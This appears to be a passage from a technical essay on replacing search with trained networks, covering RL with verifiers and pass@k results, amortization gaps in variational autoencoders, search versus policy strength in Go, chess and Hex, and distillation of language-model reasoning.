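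Yao and colleagues propose that both sides describe a stage of the same process. Early in training, the model mostly reinforces good answers that it already samples often, and rare answers that might be better get almost no updates. Later, once the common answers are close to their maximum probability, a rare better answer becomes more likely when the model happens to sample it. This would explain why longer runs look better. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their run was far shorter than ProRL's and used one set of mathematics problems, so it may never have reached the second stage.

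#### What a falling pass@256 can hide

Chen and colleagues accept the falling numbers but dispute the conclusion. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is around one in eight, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256 much. It can only narrow the range of answers the model gives, which may hurt it on other problems. Most updates go to problems like this, so overall pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

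Chen and colleagues found that some problems the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. They also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above that of the untrained model. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these problems, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and every answer had the same reward. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This lowers the probability of the wrong answers and raises that of everything else, including correct answers the model has not yet sampled.

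The method that they built from these findings weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. Compared with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, it avoids nearly all the damage:

| Pass@256 | Before training | After REINFORCE | After Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
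| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Only AIME 2025 shows a clear gain over the untrained model, and ten points on that test equal three problems. The results are good evidence that training need not narrow a model, but weaker evidence that it broadens one by much.

#### Help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by adding outside help. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability, gave it a stronger teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then trained it with GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. In 38 other cases, a model could no longer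 solve a problem it had solved before.

The average of −0.5 for plain GRPO combines large gains and losses. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 36.7%, while a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Some starting scores are strangely low. A version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit or to present answers correctly.

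The teacher's solutions also make this a test of distillation as much as of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every *k* they tested. With a teacher, the loop depends on an existing stronger model, so it does not help a developer whose own model is the strongest available.

#### Reliable steps and long chains

As in the earlier example of squaring a number a thousand times, a small gain per step can decide whether a model completes a long chain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training creates new abilities this way. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 410 attempts (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it succeeds about one time in six (0.7⁵). Given 256 attempts, the untrained model has a 46%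 chance of at least one success, so it appears to be catching up, as Yue and colleagues observed. With twenty steps instead of five, the untrained model would need about 29 billion attempts on average and the trained one about 1,250, a gap that no realistic value of *k* would close.

Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebra systems, so that the models could not have seen the rules. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills, including some single operations, got worse because the training maximizes the average reward, which can improve performance on one kind of problem while reducing it on another.

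Mazes give a similar result. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that takes images as input solved no mazes of five or more steps in 512 attempts. After training, it solved mazes of up to about six steps and about 10% of mazes with two turns, on which it had always failed before. The paper's claim that the untrained model had no valid solutions at all is too strong, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would also often fail 512 times in a row.

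Improving the individual steps is not always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several calculations, each needing the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five when the earlier fine-tuning data included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when the data included only separate calculations, even though the model could do each one. Wang and colleagues' models did learn to chain calculations after practicing only single operations, perhaps because they had already seen many chained calculations in ordinary text.

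The evidence therefore supports Yue and colleagues' measurements more than their broadest conclusion. On short problems, with training runs of a few hundred steps, training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones. On long chains of reasoning, greater reliability can let the model solve problems that no practical amount of sampling would have solved before. Expert iteration needs only this second effect to continue, because a problem the model now solves one time in six can supply training data for the next round.

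### Reasoning as jumps between clusters

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, model the loop mathematically and prove what each part contributes. They treat reasoning as a random walk over statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a dense cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another. The walk rarely takes hard steps, so it can stay in one cluster for a long time. The term "metastable" comes from physics, where it describes a system that stays in one state for a long time before jumping to another.

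Suppose there are *K* clusters of about *M* statements each, and a hard step has a probability of about ε at the statement where it starts. The walk spends about 1/*M* of its time at such a statement, so it needs about *M*/ε steps to leave a cluster. A problem that requires about *K* hard steps therefore takes about *KM*/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten clusters of 100 statements and ε at one in a million, that is about a billion steps.

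The search in their model starts several random walks from the same statement. The walks first map the cluster they start in, then continue until they leave it, and the program records each exit as a hard step. Finding essentially all the hard steps this way takes about *KM*/ε steps, the same as solving a single problem without the search. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the recorded steps from ε to nearly ε_max, which is about 1/*M*, again ignoring logarithms. In the example, a problem now takes about 100,000 steps instead of a billion. By the formula for when amortizing is worthwhile, the search has saved as many steps as it took after about one problem, provided the model has already learned the graph, which takes far longer.

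Distillation goes further because a small model can learn only the moves between clusters and ignore the easy steps inside them. It then finds the route in about *K* moves (ten in the example), however rare the hard steps were originally. A weaker model can fill in the easy steps afterwards. The small model also needs only *K*² weights (100), while the original has (*KM*)² (a million).

Kim and colleagues also proved that some searches have to go far from known solutions. In their second task, the learner must compute a value that changes at each hard step of a solution and at no easy one, so it has to know which steps were hard. Even when given the finished solution and a full map of everything within a bounded number of steps around it, a learner using gradient methods needs computation that grows exponentially with *K*. This is because some easy steps are also rare, and the learner can't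 distinguish a rare step inside a cluster from one leading out of it until it has explored the whole cluster.

In this example, reinforcement learning only makes steps the original model could already take more likely, as Yue and colleagues say of real systems. That alone cuts the computation needed per problem ten-thousandfold. The reduction depends on the assumption, which favors amortization, that every problem draws on the same limited set of hard steps, so a search that finds them once can serve all later problems. If each new problem needed a hard step of its own, the search would have to start over each time.

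## What is lost when a network replaces search

In the mathematical model at the end of the previous section, the trained network keeps everything the search found. Real networks usually lose some of it. Researchers can measure this loss, called the amortization gap, separately from the search's own mistakes.

### The gap in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns to model data such as images. One network, the decoder, turns a short list of numbers called the latent code into an image. Training it requires working out which codes could have produced a given image. The exact probability distribution over those codes, called the posterior, would require trying every possible code, so engineers look for the closest bell-shaped distribution instead. For a code of 50 numbers, this distribution has 100 settings, a mean and a spread for each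 number.

An optimizer can find good settings for one image by adjusting them step by step. This is search, because the computation serves only that image. The other network, the encoder, outputs all 100 settings in one pass. Training it on many images amortizes the search.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured what the encoder loses. Let log *p*(*x*) be the log-probability that the decoder gives to image *x*. Any distribution *q* over codes provides a lower bound on it, *L*[*q*], and the bound gets tighter as *q* gets closer to the posterior. If *q* is the encoder's distribution and *q*\* is the best bell-shaped one for that image, then

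log *p*(*x*) − *L*[*q*] = (log *p*(*x*) − *L*[*q*\*]) + (*L*[*q*\*] − *L*[*q*]).

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which would remain however long the optimizer ran, because the posterior may not be bell-shaped. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the further loss from using one network instead of optimizing separately for each image.

For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, log *p*(*x*) averaged −89.80 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The best bell-shaped distributions gave −91.23 and the encoder gave −92.57, so the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. The optimizer checked its progress every 100 steps and stopped after ten checks without improvement, so it took at least 1,000 steps per image, while the encoder took one pass.

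| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% | 3.09 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (color photos) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% | not tested |

Some increase in the amortization gap from MNIST to CIFAR is expected, because an MNIST digit has 784 values and a simplified CIFAR image has 3,072. But even per value, the gap was about seven times as large on CIFAR. The approximation gap stayed fairly small, partly because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and learned to make the posteriors nearly Gaussian.

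Widening each encoder layer from 200 to 500 units cut the amortization gap by 17% on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST. When Cremer and colleagues kept a trained MNIST decoder but replaced its encoder with one that had no hidden layers, the gap rose to 43 nats.

### Larger encoders and extra steps

These gaps were all measured on training images. Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit more than decoders. On new images, a larger encoder lost much of its advantage and did worse than a smaller encoder that could output more flexible distributions.

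In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) deliberately restricted the encoder. They added random noise to its input during training, which pushes it to treat similar images alike. On test images, the inference gap fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 on a small set of silhouettes. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, it rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6. The decoder's fit to new images improved by 0.5 to 1 nat on all three. These datasets are small and easy to overfit, so the result may not carry over to networks that train on billions of examples.

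Another way to narrow the gap is to keep a little of the search. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) trained an encoder that runs several times on the same image. Each step takes in the current settings and the direction in which they should change, then outputs better settings. An ordinary encoder is roughly the one-step case. On MNIST, versions with 2, 5, 10 and 16 steps all beat the one-pass encoder, and more steps gave better results. The learned procedure also reached better settings than standard optimizers in fewer steps. The benefit was only 0.3 nats on MNIST, but on a collection of news articles, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty) fell from 323 to 285.

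Marino and colleagues' network learned to search efficiently, so it could spend more computation on an image when a single pass was not enough. AlphaZero similarly uses its network to guide a search during play.

### A gap that comes from the design of the network

Sometimes the gap has an identifiable cause in the network's design. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) studies networks that replace a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown curve from *n* measured points and states how uncertain each prediction is. The work for the exact calculation grows with *n*³, so twice as many points take eight times the work. A neural process handles all the points in one pass, with work proportional to *n*. It turns each point into a list of features and averages the lists.

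Averaging the features of measured points loses information. Suppose the only unknown is how steeply a curve tilts around the middle of the interval from 0 to 1. Measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 determine the tilt much better than measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. In Young's example, the remaining uncertainty is 0.30 for the wide pair and 0.94 for the narrow one, on a scale where 1 means no information. But each point's feature is its signed position relative to the middle, which averages to zero for both pairs, so the network must produce the same output for both.

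If the network also averages the products of features, it can distinguish the pairs, because squares do not cancel. Young proved that this change shrinks the amortization gap from order 1/*n* to 1/*n*². In experiments with three features, the gap fell as *n*^−0.81 with plain averaging and as *n*^−1.75 with products. Adding products made the gap 5 times smaller with 50 points and 50 times smaller with 500. With eight features, the two designs did about equally well at 50 points because the extra features had little effect on the answer.

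Another error does not shrink with more data. In a Gaussian process, uncertainty depends only on where the points lie, but the neural process combines the locations and measured values into one summary, so its uncertainty also varies with the values. When the values changed and the locations stayed fixed, its uncertainty varied about as much with 1,000 points as with 5. Young recommends computing uncertainty from the locations alone, which assumes that all the curves come from one known family. If the families differ, the measured values may help identify which one applies.

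### Capacity, coverage and optimization

A policy that replaces a search can fall short of it for the same kinds of reasons. Let *S* be the strength of the search on new instances and *A* the strength of the trained policy. Let *B* be the best strength that any setting of the policy's weights could reach, and *C* the strength of the weights that fit the training examples best. Then

*S* − *A* = (*S* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*) + (*C* − *A*).

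The term *S* − *B* is a capacity loss, and only a larger or better-designed network can reduce it. The term *B* − *C* is a coverage loss, which occurs because the training examples do not represent later instances. The term *C* − *A* is an optimization loss, which occurs when training fails to find the best weights. Nobody can compute *B* and *C* exactly for a large network, but experiments that change one factor at a time can show which loss matters.

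In the tournament among programs, the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues rated 2025 with 9 million weights, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. The first increase in size added about 60 points per doubling and the second about 40, though each rating is uncertain by about 15 points. At 40 points per doubling, closing the 412-point gap to Stockfish would take ten more doublings, to a network of almost 300 billion weights. A better design can achieve the same improvement with less computation, as Monroe's chess network showed.

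Coverage explains part of the reinforcement learning results in the previous section. Yue and colleagues' model closed much more of the gap between one attempt and 256 attempts on its training problems than on new ones, even though the network and training method were the same.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) cites earlier work on a very small network that solves Sudoku by repeatedly revising its own answer. The network's accuracy on hard puzzles fell from 87.4% to 56.5% when its developer replaced the usual training signal with an approximation that is easier to compute. The puzzles were the same and the network had the capacity to do better, so the drop came from optimization.

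### Strength with and without search in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that led to AlphaZero, rated 5,185 Elo with search. That is more than 1,500 points above the best human player, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). Its network alone rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points weaker would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) puts the gain from search at about 2,000 points and takes this as a hint that better policy training cannot easily replace search.

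KataGo, a later open-source Go program, shows a similar gap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that its strongest network at the time rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. Searching with 8 simulations per move raised that rating by about 325 points, and 512 simulations raised it by 1,762, which put the program more than 600 points above the top human. These figures are based on the assumption that rating differences between versions of KataGo carry over to games against people.

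KataGo's networks gained about equally from search whether they were weak or strong, with Elo rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of simulations. A wide gap between a network and its search therefore does not mean that training has stalled. Each KataGo network could absorb much of what the previous search had found, while the search it guided remained stronger than the network by about the same margin. In 9×9 Hex, the gain from search shrank as training went on.

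The gap is smaller in chess than in Go. Ruoss and colleagues also tested the networks of Leela Chess Zero. Its policy network, which outputs a move directly, was rated 2292. With 400 simulations per move, the program was rated 2858, a gain of 566 points. KataGo gained three times as much from a search of similar size, though draws are common in chess and may compress the ratings, which would exaggerate the difference between the games. When the program used Leela's value network to evaluate the position after each legal move and picked the best, it was rated 2418. Ruoss and colleagues count this as play without search, but it is a search one move deep, and it recovered 126 of the 566 points.

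These chess ratings all come from one tournament. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, but that rating is on a different scale, so subtracting a tournament rating from it would be meaningless.

The 2019 Hex experiments also tested policy gradient search, the closest match in games to the per-image optimizer. It plays simulated games from the current position and adjusts part of the network's weights to favor moves that win, without using a search tree. Anthony and colleagues found that it was about 65 Elo points stronger on average than a simpler search that kept the weights fixed, and only about 20 weaker than tree search. In 9×9 Hex, then, fitting the network to each position added much less strength than simulating games did.

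### Language models that skip the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to remove intermediate text from a language model's answers. The title borrows the psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. They used Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, and four slow methods:

- Rephrase and Respond rewrites the question in more detail before answering it.
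- System 2 Attention rewrites the question to remove biased or irrelevant material.
- Branch-Solve-Merge, which they used to judge other models' answers, lists criteria, scores each one separately and averages the scores.
- Chain of thought writes out reasoning steps.

The model applied each method to questions without known answers. For most tasks, the program ran the method several times and kept a question only if the results agreed. It then deleted the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the final answer directly.

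| Method and task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
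| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, school mathematics (GSM8k) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

Three of the four methods and four of the five tasks distilled well. On three tasks the student outperformed its teacher. This is possible because the training answers were majority votes or had passed a consistency check, which made them better than the answers from a single run of the slow method.

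The model reached 98% on last letters, but more than half of its improvement came from training on filtered answers, not from the slow method. When Yu and colleagues trained it instead on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. On coin flips the same control scored 54.5%, no better than the untrained model, so there the gain came from the slow method.

Distillation did not improve the model's accuracy on mathematics, which stayed at about 7%. The training set had 7,461 questions with answers, and about 57% of the answers were correct. The wrong answers may have hurt, but a student that learned anything general from the correct ones should have scored much higher. The experiment does not show whether more data would have helped or whether one pass through the network could not do the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues cite later work that removes the reasoning steps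 gradually, which works much better than removing them all at once but still does not match a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Shorter reasoning from a teacher with the answer

Newer methods try to shorten the reasoning without removing it. In self-distillation, a teacher copy of the model receives extra information, often the correct solution. A student copy doesn't receive it, and training moves the student's probability for each token closer to the teacher's. The method improved results in chemistry and programming while shortening answers.

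Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that self-distillation can harm mathematical reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model 100 problems that it sometimes solved. Without help, it answered 30% correctly and wrote 13,054 tokens on average. With the full solution in the prompt, it answered 98% correctly and averaged 1,873 tokens. Words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", fell from about 183 per answer to 9.

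They then trained the model on either 800 correct answers it had written without help or 800 it had written with the solution in view.

| Score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Trained on answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

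Every answer in both sets was correct, so a verifier that checks final answers would have accepted them all. But the model that wrote the short answers did not have to find the solutions. Copying its answers teaches the student to write as if it already had the solution, even on new problems where it has to find one.

STaR's hints may do less damage because they contain only the final answer. When Kim, Luo and colleagues gave the model the written solution without the reasoning behind it, the model still wrote 12,036 tokens, including about 160 words expressing doubt.

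The method that pulls the student toward the teacher token by token also did badly. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, it cut the model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO raised both slightly. To test whether losing words of doubt contributed to the drop, Kim, Luo and colleagues penalized those words during GRPO. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but other causes may also have contributed.

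How well the training problems cover the test problems helps explain why chemistry and mathematics differ. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions were of the same types. The programming experiment tested the model on the same 131 problems it had trained on. The mathematics set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests used new ones. When Kim, Luo and colleagues used self-distillation on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the model quickly scored high on those problems with answers up to eight times shorter. But it got worse on new problems, most of all with the smallest training sets. A short chain of thought on familiar problems can therefore look like successful amortization while the model is losing the ability to solve unfamiliar ones.

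Kim, Luo and colleagues got their best results with a fixed teacher. When the teacher slowly followed the student, as the expert does in expert iteration, each successive version was more confident, answers got shorter faster and scores fell further. In AlphaZero, the search checks the network's preferred moves against the rules and the results of games. In Kim, Luo and colleagues' method, the teacher is the same model as the student but has the solution in its prompt, and nothing in training tests whether the student could have found that solution.

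### A loop that the network learns to do without

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found a case where nearly all of the search moved into the weights. In their Attractor Models, a large transformer, the backbone, proposes a list of numbers that represents the next token. A smaller network then refines the proposal repeatedly until it stops changing, at what mathematicians call a fixed point or an attractor. Training adjusts both networks so that the refined result predicts the next token well.

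During training, the number of refinement steps fell to the minimum. When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad removed refinement after training and read the prediction from the backbone, quality stayed at or near its refined level. They call this equilibrium internalization. Parcae, a competing looped model, kept improving until about eight loops. The backbone of a 140-million-weight Attractor Model alone matched or beat a Parcae model of the same size running all eight.

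The backbone alone also beat ordinary transformers with more weights. Since the backbone is an ordinary transformer, this is good evidence of an optimization loss. A network of that size could represent a better predictor than standard training finds, and the refinement loop gave the backbone a better target.

The advantage over larger models is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. On two of four measures, including predicting the last word of a passage, its 770-million-weight model with refinement beat a plain transformer that had 1.3 billion weights and twice the training data. It was slightly behind on the other two. Most next tokens in ordinary text may also need little refinement, which would leave little search for the weights to absorb.

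Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also tested the loop on tasks that plainly need it. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, a looped model with 27 million weights solved 91.4%, while a plain transformer of the same size solved none. On hard mazes, the looped model solved 93.1% and the plain transformer again solved none. For these puzzles they used a different version of the model, without a backbone to make a first proposal, and they did not report what happens when the loop is removed. The plain transformer's failure suggests that removing the loop could affect these puzzles very differently from ordinary text.

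## How search cost grows with difficulty

A network trained on search results may retain only part of what the search found. On hard problems, the search may find nothing with any feasible amount of compute, and then it makes no difference how well the network could have learned.

A program that tries every sequence of *d* steps, with *b* options at each step, has to examine *b*^*d* sequences, so doubling the number of steps squares the work. The work of searching is *superlinear* when it grows more than proportionally with the size of the problem, usually because the number of sequences grows as *b*^*d*.

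By a common rule of thumb, a chess player has 35 legal moves per position. The next ten moves can then go in 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15, ways, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need a month. Chess programs use a trained policy to rule out most moves immediately. If only two moves per position are worth examining, 2^10 = 1,024 lines remain. The number of options per step that a guided search has to explore is its *effective branching factor*. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, but with a much smaller base.

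The table shows how deep a search can go if it can afford to examine a million sequences.

| Effective branching factor | Steps reached | Extra steps from doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.1 | 1.7 |

Exponential growth of the search tree therefore does not by itself stop a training loop from improving. As long as each round of training lowers the branching factor, the search gets deeper on the same compute budget. Once the factor stops falling, searching deeper requires more compute, and depth grows only at the slow rate in the last column.

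The same arithmetic applies to language models that sample whole answers. As in Wang and colleagues' example of chained steps, a model that gets each of *d* steps right with probability *q* needs (1/*q*)^*d* attempts on average, so 1/*q* takes the place of *b*. Tree search depends on the policy in a similar way. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) trained a theorem prover from scratch and found that a proof's probability under the policy was a usable estimate of how long tree search would take to find it.

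### Hex on boards of different sizes

Measuring how much of the exponential growth in search remains after learning requires a task whose difficulty can be raised in even steps. Hex works well because its rules are the same on a board of any size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the smallest with a single neuron and the largest with eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million matches. A version of MoHex, the tournament program mentioned earlier, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set its rating to zero, so every other rating measures the distance from perfect play.

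On every board, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until play was perfect. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute is therefore about 150 points stronger and wins roughly 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

Each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. From 3×3 to 9×9, compute grew by a factor of 7^6, or about 118,000, while the number of cells grew by a factor of nine. The number of ways to fill those cells with two colors and blanks grew by a factor of 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34. Learning avoided nearly all of that growth, but compute still grew much faster than the number of cells.

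The compute a network needed to play better than random also grew with each step up in board size, about fourfold according to Jones, though the curve fitted to the data implies closer to twofold. A flat performance curve early in training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that learning has stalled.

Perfect play on 9×9 took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the time kept growing sevenfold with each one-step increase in board size, the same card would need about 300 days for 13×13. Jones has some evidence that this kind of extrapolation works in Hex. Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit.

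Each network improved along an S-shaped curve and then leveled off, and small networks leveled off below perfect play. The best result still rose with the compute budget because larger networks kept improving past the level where smaller ones stalled.

Jones also varied the search at play time on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times more search without losing strength, down to a single evaluation per move. At that rate, amortizing a 64-position search entirely into the weights takes about 34 times more training compute. Jones had expected training to replace less search than this, because search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

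### Other games, and a different kind of plateau

The number of options per move is a poor predictor of how playing strength grows with compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, which has at most 7 moves per turn, and on Pentago, which has up to 288. They measured playing strength as γ, defined so that player *i* expects a share γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ) of the points against player *j*. An Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. Jones's result for Hex corresponds to a power of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros do not know why strength grows so much faster in Hex, but suggest that the game or the choice of network could be responsible.

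*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law in compute. This relationship has no built-in limit, and chess engines may keep improving for many more orders of magnitude of compute, long after they can beat any human. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted the same kind of line to single-player tasks by treating two agents' scores on a task as the result of a match.

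In Connect Four, the trend departed from a straight line only when networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. A training loop that plateaus at that level does so because the network already plays almost perfectly.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on two other games, checkers and Oware (an African board game in which players capture seeds). Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play does not explain the drop, because Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

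The proposed explanation is that pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games reach the same few nearly empty positions, which make up a large part of the training data. Larger Oware networks predicted the endings better and the openings worse. The largest one first learned the openings and later forgot them. This is a poor tradeoff, because search can solve a nearly empty board by brute force, and the network helps search most in the opening. The explanation is incomplete, because removing the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. But all these networks used 300 search simulations per move, so the plateau came from training, and a larger compute budget would not have removed it.

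### A small model of a stall

Suppose that each step up in difficulty costs *g* times as much as the one before, and that the compute a lab can spend grows *h* times per period. After *t* periods the lab has *h*^*t* times its original compute, which pays for *n* further steps when *g*^*n* = *h*^*t*. Progress is therefore

*n*/*t* = log *h* / log *g* steps per period.

With Jones's *g* of 7 and compute that doubles every year, this is 0.36 steps per year, or one step every 2.8 years.

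| Cost multiplier per step, *g* | Years per step if compute doubles yearly | Years per step if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

In this model, a loop never stops. It counts as stalled when a step takes longer than anyone is willing to wait, which depends partly on who is funding it.

In this model, a program that does everything with a tenth of the compute gains log 10 / log 7, or 1.2 steps, once, and progress then returns to one step every 2.8 years. Lowering *g* from 7 to 4 speeds up every later step. Training has the first effect if it only makes the policy faster and the second if it lowers the effective branching factor.

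The relevant *g* is the one that remains after learning. Jones's 7 already reflects everything the networks learned, whereas the 35 of the chess tree includes work that no trained program does. The value of *g* also depends on what counts as a step, and one more row and column of Hex is not comparable to one more year of school mathematics. Whether language models face a *g* this large is left to the discussion of forecasts.

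Search also takes up only part of the time in a training loop. Braun, whose chess system came up earlier, tried a rule that ended some searches early. The system ran fewer simulations, but each training cycle took almost as long as before.

### When nearly every attempt fails

This problem is worse in reinforcement learning with a verifier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the model needs about 1/*p* attempts to get one correct answer to train on. This takes little compute when *p* is one in twenty, but when *p* is one in a million and answers are 10,000 tokens long, one training example takes about ten billion tokens.

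Below a certain *p*, the training signal practically disappears. In GRPO, a group of answers that all fail provides no signal. If *p* is one in a thousand, a group of eight contains a success 0.8% of the time, so more than 99 groups in 100 provide none. Running GRPO on a single hard problem is then no better than sampling from the untrained model, because the weights do not change until a sample happens to succeed.

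The chance *p* that an attempt succeeds is roughly *q*^*d*, where *q* is the chance of getting each step right and *d* is the number of steps. Successful attempts to train on therefore become exponentially rarer with depth, just as the search tree grows exponentially. A model that gets each step right half the time needs about a million attempts, on average, to complete a twenty-step proof.

A curriculum avoids this problem by starting with shorter problems. The same model solves a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts, so it can collect training data there with little compute. If practice raises *q* from 50% to 80%, the twenty-step proof takes about 87 attempts. The method requires problems of intermediate difficulty that use the same steps, and a person or an automated system has to supply them.

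Splitting the problem into subproblems also reduces the search. Four subproblems of five steps take 4 × 32 = 128 attempts instead of about a million, because the attempts add up across subproblems instead of multiplying. But the model has to know the right intermediate statements. If a planner proposes a usable set one time in a hundred, the search takes 12,800 attempts, which is still far fewer than a million.

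The remaining possibility is to learn from the failures. Chen and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, described earlier, is the crudest way to do this because it uses only the fact that an answer was wrong. More information is often available.

### Learning from error messages

A program that crashes leaves an error message, which holds much more information than a reward of zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it for self-distillation, the method described earlier, by putting the message in the teacher's prompt. The model writes a program, and the tests return, for example, a division by zero on line 73 together with the input that caused it. With this message in view, the teacher recomputes the probability of every token in the failed attempt. Each token then gets the score

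log (probability with the message / probability without it).

If a token's probability drops when the message is added to the context, that token is probably related to the error, so credit and blame go to particular tokens instead of the whole answer.

They also applied this to one problem at a time, under the name Test-Time Self-Distillation. The model makes 16 attempts, updates its weights from the feedback, and tries again. This counts as search under the definitions used here, even though it changes the weights, because the computation serves a single problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that self-distilled models got worse when they moved on to new problems, but that harm doesn't arise here because the model works on only one.

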